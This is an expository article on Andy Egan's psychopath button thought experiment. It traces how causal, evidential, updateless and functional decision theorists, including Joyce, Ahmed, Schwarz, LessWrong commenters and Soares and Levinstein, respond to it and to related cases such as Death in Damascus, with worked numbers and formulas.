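# Egan's psychopath button in the debate over functional and updateless decision theory

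## Egan's button and the first replies, 1978 to 2014

The psychopath button is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. The philosopher Andy Egan (2005) used it in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* to argue against causal decision theory (CDT), the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and contributors to LessWrong, a discussion forum closely tied to MIRI, later used the case in arguing for functional decision theory. On that theory, an agent should choose whichever output of its decision procedure would turn out best, counting everything that depends on the output.

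A case roughly like Egan's appeared in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper, one of the founding statements of CDT. In that case, Death in Damascus, a man trying to avoid Death finds that each city looks worse the more firmly he plans to go there. Egan added a case where most people feel sure of the answer.

### Paul's choice

Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them. But he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Should he press it?

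In a 2007 paper in the *Philosophical Review*, Egan answers that pressing the button is irrational. He credits the case to David Braddon-Mitchell. Egan also has a companion case, the Murder Lesion, about a would-be assassin who may have a brain lesion that spoils her aim, but he reports that some people lack a clear intuition about it. He relies mainly on the button because he found that nearly everyone has the intuition about that case, and one good counterexample is enough for his purposes.

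Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the theory that CDT replaced, an agent should choose the act she would be happiest to learn she had done. The standard objection to EDT uses the story of Susan, who likes to smoke. Smoking does not cause cancer in the story, but a lesion tends to cause both, so smokers get cancer more often. Learning that she smoked would be bad news for Susan, so EDT counts against smoking, even though abstaining would do nothing for her health. Most philosophers who hear the story think she should smoke.

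Write s for a state of the world, a for an act, and u for how good the result of that act is in that state. The two theories then value an act as follows, summing over the states:

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s, a)

CDT: V(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) u(s, a)

The "do" treats the act as an intervention, so the act can change the probabilities of things it causes but not of things it is merely a symptom of. Egan uses David Lewis's older formulation, in which the agent weighs "dependency hypotheses", complete accounts of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. In EDT she weights these hypotheses by her credences (degrees of belief) conditional on the act, and in CDT by her unconditional credences. The two formulations of CDT are equivalent for the button case.

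Some numbers make the clash visible. Say that pressing is worth −90 to Paul if he is a psychopath and +10 if he is not, and that refraining is worth 0 either way. His credence that he is a psychopath starts at 0.05. It would be 0.95 if he learned that he had pressed, and 0.01 if he learned that he had refrained. Then pressing comes out as:

EDT: 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85

CDT: 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = +5

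Pressing the button does not turn anyone into a psychopath, so CDT's formula uses Paul's initial 0.05 probability that he is one, and pressing beats refraining. Egan objects to this result. He argues that CDT gets Susan's case right and Paul's wrong for the same reason, which is that it ignores what the act would reveal. This omission doesn't matter for Susan, because smoking harms her in neither state, but it matters for Paul, because pressing would reveal something about what the button would do to him.

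The objection rests on the principle that it is irrational to take whichever of two options you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. Egan allows that a long shot can be worth taking if the prize is big enough, but a gain of 10 is too small to justify a likely loss of 90. He also gives a starker example. Suppose you have a time machine and want to save a document that burned in the library of Alexandria. You could smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. You have capable accomplices and years to prepare, so before you settle on a plan you may well think that an attempt to prevent the fire would succeed. But you know the fire happened, so you know that any such attempt fails. An agent who ranks plans by the first, unconditional belief can end up choosing the plan that is certain to fail. Egan, who had been a causal decision theorist himself, thought these cases refuted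 the theory and regretted that he had nothing to replace it with.

### What Paul learns by leaning

The figure of +5 depends on a credence that Paul cannot maintain. Let p be his credence that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.95p + 0.01(1 − p), or 0.01 + 0.94p, which equals 0.05 only if p is about 4.3%. So Paul starts out nearly certain that he will refrain, and pressing looks good only from that starting point. Egan notes a similar constraint on his assassin, whose credences are coherent only if she thinks she probably won't shoot.

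As p rises, the causal value of pressing falls. With the numbers above it is 9 − 94p:

| Credence in pressing | Credence in being a psychopath | CDT value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | +9 |
| 4.3% | 5% | +5 |
| 7% | 7.6% | +2.4 |
| 9.6% | 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 19.8% | −9.8 |
| 50% | 48% | −38 |
| 100% | 95% | −85 |

If Paul has decided to press, he should think that pressing would be a disaster, but if he has decided to refrain, he should think that he is giving up 9 units of value. This is an example of decision instability, in which becoming more confident that you will do one thing makes the other look better.

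Frank Arntzenius, in "No Regrets" (2008), and Joyce, in *Synthese* (2012), based a defense of CDT on this feature. As Joyce describes the cases, choosing an act gives the agent evidence about what the act will cause, and that evidence undercuts the reason for choosing it. The agent can get this evidence without giving anything up, so a sensible agent takes it into account before she acts. Paul begins with a 4.3% credence that he will press, sees that pressing is worth +5, and leans a little further toward it. At 7% he is slightly more confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing is worth only +2.4, but that is still positive, so he keeps leaning. At about 9.6% his credence in psychopathy reaches 0.10 and the two acts tie. If he overshoots to 20%, the value of pressing drops to −9.8 and he leans back. He settles at a deliberational equilibrium, where his credences about his own act are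 such that further reflection no longer changes the comparison; the +5 was calculated before he reached it.

Arntzenius and Joyce disagree about what happens once the agent reaches equilibrium. For Arntzenius, the theory prescribes a "mixed" decision, a state in which the agent is about 90% confident that she will refrain. For Joyce, the agent then judges the acts equally good and may pick either, so Paul may press or refrain. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

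That permission to press is where the reply to Egan looks weakest, because his intuition was that pressing is irrational, not merely that it isn't required. The two options are tied, but the regrets they lead to are unequal. If Paul picks refraining, he will think afterwards that he probably gave up something worth 9. If he picks pressing, he will think that he has almost certainly killed himself. Joyce's account removes the charge that CDT *demands* the fatal act, but not the charge that CDT allows it.

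Schwarz (2021), in *CDT for reflective agents*, defends a version closer to Arntzenius's and adds an argument about how Paul could be in this position at all. Suppose that pressing were the rational choice and that Paul knew himself to be rational. He would then know that he was going to press, and could not be confident that he was no psychopath. So the case as usually told, with Paul sure of his own sanity and CDT in favor of pressing, needs a Paul who believes himself irrational, and it is unclear what norms of ideal rationality even imply for such a person. In the ordinary case Paul can see which way he is leaning, and CDT supports neither firm decision. What it supports is indecision, 90% toward doing nothing and 10% toward pressing. (Schwarz gets 10% where the table has 9.6% because he treats pressing as a perfect sign of psychopathy.)

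Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who favors EDT, challenged Arntzenius to explain how anyone can be 90% sure of refraining while indifferent between refraining and pressing, and asked whether such an agent has given up her agency. Schwarz answers with Buridan's ass, the animal stuck between two equally good stacks of hay. It can resolve to go to the left stack, and so be confident of going left, without preferring it. He grants that the button may still involve some loss of agency. If reasons cannot settle the matter, some process below the level of reasoning has to, and then Paul fully controls his state of indecision but has only probabilistic control over whether he presses.

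### Ahmed and Newcomb's problem

Ahmed's main argument instead used Newcomb's problem, the most famous puzzle in the field, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Followers of CDT take both boxes because their choice can't affect whether the money is there, while followers of EDT take one because people who do so nearly always get the $1,000,000.

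In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if cases like Newcomb's don't already refute CDT, Egan's don't either, and that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever argument there is against CDT. Another version of the abstract is worded more positively: if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about the button too. This is uncomfortable for anyone who takes two boxes and refuses to press, which is probably a common combination among philosophers.

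In his later book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed supports the claim by comparing three choices. Button A is Paul's button. Button B does the same thing for a small fee, but pressing it is not a sign of psychopathy.

- Given only B or nothing, Paul should press B. With a fee of 1 and his credence at 0.05, it is worth +4.
- Given only A or B, he faces a Newcomb problem. A is better by the amount of the fee whether or not he is a psychopath, though pressing A is terrible news. A two-boxer has to say A.
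- So A beats B and B beats nothing. Then A beats nothing, and Paul should press in the original case.

Schwarz replies that the value of a button depends on the other options, because they affect what Paul expects himself to do. The worked example supports this. When Paul must press A or B, CDT leads him to A, he becomes 95% confident that he is a psychopath, and A is worth −85 to him. CDT favors A only because B is now worth −86. When the choice was between B and doing nothing, B was worth +4. The chain of preferences therefore uses two different values for B, and it works only if Paul's opinion of himself stays fixed while his options change.

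Schwarz also finds the forced choice itself odd. The psychopaths die either way, so it is unclear why unwillingness to pay a fee would reveal psychopathy, unless we imagine that psychopaths tend to follow CDT.

I think the reply works for agents who watch themselves deliberate, and that Ahmed's argument works against anyone who wants to apply CDT to credences fixed in advance.

The puzzles also differ in a way that bears on his conditional. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000 whatever the agent's credence about the prediction, so nothing she learns from her own leaning can change the ranking. Pressing the button, however, is better than refraining only while Paul's credence that he is a psychopath stays under 10%.

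### The button on LessWrong

Egan's button reached LessWrong in a comment on *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which retells Newcomb's story with a superintelligence, Omega, as the predictor. The commenter quoted the button case and another of Egan's cases, Newcomb's Firebomb, which has the same structure but puts money at stake instead of lives. In the Firebomb, the $1,000,000 is certainly in its box, but if the predictor expects you to take both boxes, it wires a bomb to the button you would press to do so. Pressing it then burns the million. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 if there is no bomb and loses $999,000 if there is one, so by CDT's formula it is the better act only if your credence in the bomb is below one in a thousand.

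Another comment in that thread suggested looking at the counterfactuals. On this account, standard CDT picks the act that would be best if a small miracle changed your decision but not your psychology. The miracle could instead give you a different disposition earlier on, or change the mathematical fact about which decision a brain like yours leads to. The comment does not work out what any of this implies for Paul, but the last suggestion is close to what functional decision theorists later developed.

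*Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, by a contributor whom a commenter addresses as Stuart, relayed Egan's method for producing such cases. EDT gets into trouble when one thing causes both an act and a bad outcome. Egan's method makes trouble for CDT by changing the common cause so that it produces the act and also makes the act harmful. In the modified story, a rare gene inclines people to smoke and makes smokers vulnerable to cancer. Psychopathy plays the same role in Paul's case, since it inclines people to press the button and makes pressing it deadly. The post notes that the gene has to be rare, because with a common gene CDT would also favor abstaining. The equivalent condition for Paul is a starting credence under 10% that he is a psychopath.

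Commenters disagreed about whether CDT was at fault. One reader with a background in causal statistics thought that CDT fails in the modified story because it is "leaving info on the table". The reader pointed out that epidemiologists often ask how a treatment affects the people who would naturally take it, which is called the effect of treatment on the treated. On the worked numbers, that effect is −85 for people who would naturally press the button, so an agent following a theory that used it would not press, and the theory would still be causal. This has much in common with Joyce's demand that the agent use what she learns from her own inclination, and another commenter linked to Joyce's paper.

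A more hostile commenter called Egan's examples generally worthless or wrong. The commenter argued that Paul can write "only a psychopath would push the button" into his causal model as "if I push the button, I will be a psychopath", and that under CDT he should then not press. That follows, but it changes the problem by making pressing a cause of psychopathy. In Egan's story, Paul either is or isn't a psychopath before he decides, and the influence of psychopathy on pressing is enough to make pressing strong evidence that he is one.

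*Decision theory and "winning"*, a draft FAQ section that lukeprog wrote with much help from crazy88, addressed the complaint that two-boxers end up poor. It presented Joyce's answer, from a 1999 book, that Newcomb's problem rewards a type of agent and that two-boxing is still the better decision whichever type you are. The draft then mentioned the button as a reason someone who accepts this answer might still prefer benchmark theory to CDT. Benchmark theory, which the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood proposed, scores an act in each state against a standard for that state, such as the average of the available payoffs, and weights the scores by probabilities conditional on the act. Two-boxing beats the average by $500 whatever the predictor did. On the worked numbers, pressing the button scores −42.5 and refraining scores −4.5, so a benchmark theorist takes both boxes and does not press the button.

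One reader of the draft was surprised that the button had not come up more often on LessWrong, and after a quick look proposed a solution that starts with a safe button, which kills every psychopath except the presser. Paul would surely press that one, given what he wants. That gives him strong evidence that he is a psychopath, so under CDT he should not press the real button. The reader had not read Joyce's reply but had reached its core idea, and someone responded with a link to Joyce's paper. The argument moves a little too quickly, because it treats willingness to press the safe button as evidence of psychopathy, while Egan's Paul suspects only people who press the dangerous one.

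The fullest exchange came in 2014, in the comments on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a post written partly to explain to outsiders why MIRI worked on decision theory. A commenter asked about the button in reply to a defender of CDT who held that one should defect in a prisoner's dilemma against one's own clone. (In a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.) The defender would not press the button, and thought that CDT failed here because it did not let you update on your own actions. Someone else replied that what CDT lets you update on is debated, and again pointed to Joyce. When another participant suggested that wanting psychopaths dead was already a bad sign about a would-be presser, the questioner stipulated that pretty much everyone wants this and only psychopaths act on it, which also rules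 out the safe button.

The questioner then asked why your own act should be evidence of whether you are a psychopath but not of what your clone will do. The defender answered that whether to press the button depends on what you believe, while defecting is better whatever you believe about the clone. The questioner valued each act by the probabilities conditional on that act, which is EDT's formula and leads to cooperating with the clone as well as leaving the button alone. Joyce's agent instead revises a single credence in light of the act she is leaning towards, then uses that credence to evaluate both acts. She can therefore treat her leaning as evidence when deciding about the button and still defect against her clone.

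One commenter in the thread raised a point that neither formula covered. If only a psychopath would push the button, the commenter wrote, then your possibly non-psychopathic nature limits which decision algorithms you can follow. The other participants had mostly treated psychopathy as a fact about Paul that his reasoning could only uncover, while this commenter treated it as partly a fact about the reasoning itself.

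## Death in Damascus and the arrival of functional decision theory, 2009 to 2017

When that comment appeared in 2014, LessWrong users had spent five years discussing decision theories built around algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the forum and co-founded MIRI, had often mentioned his "timeless" decision theory without publishing it. Wei Dai grew tired of waiting and, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), assembled an alternative from ideas on the forum and a few new ones.

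Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. It has source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data, and must return some output Y. If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with that input gets Y, and so does any program that calls a different routine that always gives the same answers, even if the two never interact. Dai calls these effects logical consequences, and treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent should return the output whose consequences have the highest expected utility.

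The theory later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because of how the algorithm handles X. Unlike an ordinary agent, Dai's agent still cares about what would have happened on tails after it sees a coin land heads. In a case called counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Suppose you start with $100, Omega predicts perfectly, and the coin lands heads. Under both CDT and EDT you keep your money, since you can no longer get the $10,000. Under UDT you compare the average result of each answer over both outcomes of the flip. Paying gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 and refusing gives $100, so you pay.

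### Policies and acts

Dai's first version chose an output only for the input it had received. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the flaw Dai found in this. An agent sees the result of a coin flip and then asks for either $10 or $20. The experimenters also simulate what it would have asked for had the coin landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that expects its counterpart to ask for $10 will also ask for $10, even though both could have asked for $20.

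Dai fixed this by having the agent choose a policy, a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation it might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out. For every possible policy f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is how good a history is, and M(f, E) is how likely the agent thinks that history is if it follows f. It finds the best policy before looking at any input, and then does whatever that policy assigns to the input it receives. In the coin game there are four policies. Asking for $20 on both sides pays $20, asking for $10 on both sides pays $10, and the two mixed policies pay nothing.

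If an agent observes nothing before deciding, its policy has only one entry, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The agent also has nothing to update on, so it acts on its prior beliefs. Paul is in this position. He has two acts and therefore two policies, and the distinction between updating and not updating, which gave UDT its name, makes no difference to him. The other part of Dai's proposal, that an agent should count the logical consequences of its output, might make a difference.

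Yudkowsky replied the same month with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary of his own theory. The next year he wrote it up at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), which mentions Egan's hope that some third theory would succeed where EDT and CDT had failed, and proposes one. A timeless agent chooses as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is running, wherever else that computation runs. Dai's agent works out what is probable given that S returns Y, which is close to EDT. Yudkowsky instead kept CDT's graph of what depends on what and added a node for the result of the computation.

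The theory took its current name and form in 2017, in two papers from MIRI. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), by Nate Soares of MIRI and the academic philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, describes functional decision theory (FDT) as a generalization of UDT and a successor to timeless decision theory. The longer paper, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), sets out more of the theory. FDT kept Yudkowsky's graphs. According to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong, Dai did not endorse that part.

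### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the central idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If you see 7336 on one, you can be fairly sure the other shows it too, even if they differ in design and no signal passes between them. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior *subjunctively depends* on that function. A faulty circuit in one calculator would weaken this link but not remove it.

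Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down the display of a calculator in Paris would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if the Paris one had been green.

An ordinary causal graph does not capture this. In his 2009 summary, Yudkowsky puts one calculator on Mars and the other on Venus, and supposes that you know the exact starting state of each. Under the usual rules for causal graphs, you should then learn nothing about one calculator by observing the other. But if you haven't worked out 123 × 456 yourself, you can learn what the calculator on Venus shows by reading 56,088 on the one on Mars. The graph needs a node for the answer to the multiplication, with both displays depending on it.

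A good predictor stands to an agent roughly as one calculator stands to the other. The FDT formula differs from CDT's only in where the "do" goes:

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) u(s, a)

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P,G) = a)) u(s, a)

P is the agent's probabilities, G is her graph of what depends on what, and FDT(P,G) is the node for the output of her decision procedure when it receives those two inputs. CDT intervenes on the act, a physical event, so a prediction made yesterday stays as it was. FDT intervenes one step earlier, on the conclusion of the agent's deliberation. That changes the act, and also any copy or prediction that depends on the same conclusion. Soares and Levinstein condense this into a slogan, "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action", though the theory still ranks acts and does not ask the agent to pick an algorithm. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that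 ranks policies, which gives the same answers in the cases below.)

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent takes one box. Setting her output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000, while setting it to "both boxes" makes it 99% likely to be empty, for an expected $11,000. This reasoning applies only if the prediction depends on how she reasons. The journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed FDT agent then takes both boxes, because nothing she could conclude would have changed the prediction.

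FDT and EDT disagree about a termite case, though they may have looked alike so far. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. It sends you a letter demanding $1,000 in just two cases: there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. Once you have the letter, paying would show that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent doesn't, because her decision affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites.

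Functional decision theory requires the agent to reason about what would follow if a function returned a different output from the one it actually returns, and nobody has a full theory of such "counterlogicals". Soares and Levinstein acknowledge this and argue from cases where they think the dependencies are clear.

### Death in Damascus

They also wanted cases where intuitions agree. Newcomb's problem didn't qualify, because philosophers have been split over it for decades. Unstable problems such as Egan's button looked more promising, and they used the oldest of these, Death in Damascus, as their main example.

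In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew they were to meet in Aleppo. In Soares and Levinstein's version, the man values his life at $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. Death is a perfect predictor and chose a city yesterday. If the man and Death are in different cities tomorrow, the man lives.

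| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

Call the CDT agent Carl, as both papers do. Suppose he is 90% confident that he will stay. Since Death predicts perfectly, he should also be 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. His choice doesn't cause Death to be anywhere, so he uses that 90% to evaluate both options:

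Stay: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

Flee: 0.9 × 999 + 0.1 × (−1) = 899

Fleeing looks far better, but as Carl leans toward Aleppo he grows more confident that Death is there, and staying starts to look good again. If q is his credence that he will stay, then staying is worth 1,000 − 1,000q and fleeing is worth 1,000q − 1. These are equal at q = 0.5005. On the account that Joyce and Arntzenius gave of Egan's cases, Carl's deliberation settles at that credence, which leaves 0.4995 for fleeing.

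Soares and Levinstein suppose that Carl then decides by flipping a mental coin weighted to match. The coin is pseudo-random, meaning that Carl can't predict how it will land but Death can. Just under half the time, Carl pays $1 to travel to Aleppo and dies there. The rest of the time, he stays in Damascus, pays nothing, and dies there.

Fiona, the FDT agent, imagines her algorithm returning "flee". She then goes to Aleppo, and so does Death, which leaves her at −1. If it returns "stay", Death is in Damascus and she gets 0, so she stays. Death can rely on an appointment book instead of running a copy of her mind, because a reliable book lists Damascus only if her procedure returns "stay".

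Yudkowsky and Soares use $1,000,000 for the life and $1,000 for the journey. The ratio is the same, so Carl's equilibrium is too. They see four ways for him to get out of the loop:

- He could go on believing that he has chosen Damascus while riding to Aleppo, or the reverse.
- He could revise his beliefs all night, until Death arrives in the morning.
- He could give up after some number of rounds and follow whatever CDT recommends at that point.
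- He could randomize in a way that he can't predict himself, and reach the equilibrium.

The wasted fare is a weak objection to CDT, because Carl will die whatever he does and, at the smaller stakes, CDT costs him about 50 cents on average. It is stranger that at equilibrium he values each city at $499.50, roughly the value of an even chance of survival, even though he is certain that he will die.

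### A coin for a dollar

Ahmed devised a case in which that oddity does harm. In his Random Coin case, as Soares and Levinstein present it, fleeing costs nothing and someone offers to sell the man a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether he buys the coin but can only guess how it will land. If he buys it and uses it to choose the city, he has a 50% chance of living; otherwise, he dies.

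Carl turns the coin down because, by his own reckoning, it isn't worth the dollar. Wherever Death is, the coin gives Carl an equal chance of being in the same city or the other one, so its value after the dollar is 499: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000 − 1. Without the coin, staying is worth 1,000 − 1,000q and fleeing is worth 1,000q. These add up to 1,000, so at least one is worth 500 or more, whatever Carl expects himself to do. Even at equilibrium, both cities are worth exactly 500, which is still more than the coin.

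Carl's mistake is in how he weighs his options, not in what he believes. He accepts that Death will find him if he doesn't buy the coin, and that the coin would give him an even chance of surviving. But he weighs his options by imagining a change of city with Death's location held fixed, and in those imagined scenarios he already has at least an even chance without paying for the coin. With Yudkowsky and Soares's larger stakes, he passes up a 50% chance of something worth $1,000,000 to save $1. An EDT agent and Fiona both buy the coin, since each compares 499 with 0.

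This objection is much better than the one about the wasted fare, but it targets only some versions of CDT. In a note, Soares and Levinstein concede that Random Coin counts against Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions, and that some other version might recommend buying the coin. Someone could therefore accept their verdict on the case and try to repair CDT.

### Death on Olympus

They designed their next case to block that way out. The man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has again predicted where he will be, and escaping Death now means immortality, which he values at $1,000. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk with the gods afterwards, which he values at $1,501. Dying there is worth $1,501 − $1,001 = $500, and surviving there is worth $1,000 − $1,001 = −$1.

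| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities beat Olympus in every column, which means that each city strictly dominates it. Every standard version of CDT therefore rules out the climb, whatever the man's credences and whatever the account of deliberation or equilibrium. Soares and Levinstein know of one possible exception, a version by Wolfgang Spohn that also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Carl goes to one of the cities, meets Death and gets 0. Fiona considers only the cells where she and Death are in the same place. These are worth 0, 0 and 500, so she climbs.

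The Olympus case is more general, but less independent of Newcomb's problem. A perfect predictor ensures that going to Olympus, a dominated act, yields 500 while the acts that dominate it yield nothing. Newcomb's problem works the same way, but without the choice between two cities. Anyone who takes both boxes because doing so is better whatever the predictor did has the same reason to stay off the mountain. Random Coin may trouble such a person, since no option there dominates the coin. Olympus seems more likely to persuade people who would have taken one box anyway.

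### What dominance holds fixed

Causal decision theorists answer that where Death will be is already fixed, and nothing the man does now can change it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz applies the same reasoning to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though nearly everyone who takes one leaves with $1 million.

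In the Olympus table, Fiona meets Death on the mountain and gets 500, the lowest payoff in her column. If she had stayed in either city while Death was on Olympus, she would have received 1,000 and lived forever. On the causal view, she did well because she was lucky that Death expected her to climb, and she then made the worst choice available to her.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this assumes a great deal. One act dominates another if switching to it is never worse with everything else held constant, and the theories disagree about what "everything else" includes. CDT holds the prediction constant while the act changes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator, asked for 6288 + 1048, displays 3159 while the sum remains 7336. If the prediction can vary with the algorithm's output, climbing does better and Fiona never takes a dominated act. EDT also has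 a dominance principle, under which people in the smoking story should abstain. The argument from dominance therefore only restates CDT's way of comparing acts and cannot count as separate evidence for the theory.

That much seems right, but it doesn't follow that FDT makes the correct comparisons. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by how much utility each kind of agent ends up with, which is no more neutral. This test compares a climber whom Death expected on Olympus with a man whom Death expected in Damascus. A causal decision theorist will say that the two faced different situations, and that the climber's was better from the start.

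Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript comes closer to identifying what divides the two sides. He grants that any deterministic agent who weighs her options imagines impossible worlds, because her algorithm returns only one answer and she has to picture it returning others. A timeless agent doesn't yet know which of these worlds are impossible, whereas a causal agent imagines worlds that he could already know to be impossible, such as one where a perfect predictor gets his choice wrong. Yudkowsky also proposes a test in which the agent tries the other option once, out of curiosity. If Carl tried Aleppo, he would find Death waiting there, although he had reasoned that going there would save him.

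Yudkowsky also gives the causal theorist's reply, which is that the proper test would use an outside force, unknown to the predictor, to push the agent into the other option. If a force that Death had not foreseen dragged Carl to Aleppo, he would survive, as CDT predicts. Each test gives the result that its own theory predicts. The choice between the tests depends on whether an agent who asks "what if I went to Aleppo?" is asking about a different bodily movement or a different conclusion to the reasoning.

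The second reading is well supported when the predictor is perfect, because the problem itself ties Death's whereabouts to how the man decides. But Egan's story has no predictor, only the man's belief about the kind of person who would press the button.

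## Why functional decision theory refuses to press

Egan's story has no predictor, so FDT gives no verdict on it until someone specifies what in the story depends on Paul's reasoning. In the longer of the two 2017 papers, Yudkowsky and Soares never discuss the button, and they cite Egan only once, for the point that CDT does better than EDT in the smoking lesion problem. The conclusion that FDT refuses to press comes from a short passage in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares and Levinstein presented at a conference in 2017. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020.

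"Cheating Death in Damascus" uses the button to show more of how FDT works, and relies on Death on Olympus as the counterexample to CDT. It concedes, against Egan, that CDT on Joyce's account gets the button case "close to right". Carl, who follows CDT, ends up nearly sure that he will refrain, but he may still toss a heavily biased coin and press with a small probability, about 9.6% on the worked numbers, whereas Fiona, who follows FDT, presses with probability zero.

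### Two graphs of the button

In Carl's graph, an arrow runs from his psychopathy to his act, and both affect the payoff. When he intervenes on the act, his chance of being a psychopath stays the same whatever he imagines doing, because no arrow runs from the act back to psychopathy.

In Fiona's graph, her decision procedure has one arrow to the act and another to psychopathy. No arrow runs from psychopathy to the act. When she imagines the procedure returning "press", both the act and psychopathy change.

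Soares and Levinstein justify the arrow from the procedure to psychopathy with what can be called the dispositional reading. On this reading, how a person would act in various circumstances, real or hypothetical, determines whether they are a psychopath, and their decision algorithm determines how they would act. Fiona therefore reasons, "if I pressed it, I'd be a psychopath", and does not press the button, without first having to reach an equilibrium.

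The conference version states only briefly that the trait is fixed and still tied to Fiona's decisions. The journal version gives more detail, granting that everyone is born either a psychopath or not and that nothing Fiona does can causally change which she is. But if the condition consists of dispositions to behave in certain ways, it still depends subjunctively on what she decides. This answers the objection that Paul already is or isn't a psychopath by the time he sees the button. Similarly, Death's appointment book was complete before the man chose a city, but on the FDT view it still depended on his choice.

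The comparison with the book is imperfect. A reliable book lists Damascus because its entries somehow track the man's decisions, but nothing tracks Fiona's decisions at her birth. The claim is instead that being a psychopath partly consists in deciding this way. A condition present at birth would then have to include a disposition about what to do with a button decades later, which is a strong assumption.

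With the worked numbers, Fiona values pressing at −85 and refraining at 0, exactly as an EDT agent does. The two agree because Fiona's procedure has no arrows leading into it in her graph. Intervening on such a node has the same effect on everything else as learning its value, and her act simply follows the output. (This assumes that the whole correlation between pressing and psychopathy comes from the procedure. If pressing made it certain that Fiona was a psychopath, the figure would be −90.)

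Unlike EDT, FDT counts a correlation between pressing and dying only if it runs through the agent's reasoning. Suppose the button instead kills blue-eyed people, 5% of people have blue eyes, and 95% of those who press turn out to be blue-eyed. You have never seen your own eyes. Under EDT, pressing is still worth −85, because it would be equally strong evidence that you are among those the button kills. Under FDT, it is worth +5, because no conclusion you could reach would change your eye color. For the same reason, a blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor looks only at eye color.

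### Can one press make a psychopath?

Pressing is a bad bet for Fiona whenever the probability that she is a psychopath, supposing that her procedure returns "press", is above 10%. That threshold is far below 95%, but the case for refusing still depends on whether a single decision can raise the probability above it.

Soares and Levinstein describe psychopaths as people who *tend* to act in certain ways, and one act rarely determines whether someone has such a tendency. Suppose a psychopath is anyone who would act callously in at least 10 of 20 test situations, one of which is the button. FDT's formula changes the output for one input, the situation Fiona is in. If her other 19 answers stay as they are, pressing makes her a psychopath only if exactly nine of them are callous. Suppose also that she has a 1% chance of being a psychopath even if she refrains. FDT would then recommend refraining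 only if the chance of exactly nine callous answers were above 9%.

Soares and Levinstein can reply that her other answers would change. In their view, someone who wouldn't do something in one situation isn't the kind of person who does similar things in similar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar link in their example of Fiona, who hates the gym but goes today because next week's decision will resemble this one and she expects to decide both the same way. A person who concludes that killing huge numbers of people is acceptable might well reason callously about other decisions.

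But if Fiona pressed, she would do so because she had calculated that she was probably safe and that the world would be better off. It isn't obvious that someone who reasons like this would also cheat friends or feel no remorse. To know how many of her other choices would change, she needs an account of which decisions count as similar, and Soares and Levinstein admit that they have no full theory of that. They also write that the dependencies are clear in every problem they consider, yet they begin their discussion of the button by saying it is "less clear" how to model the case.

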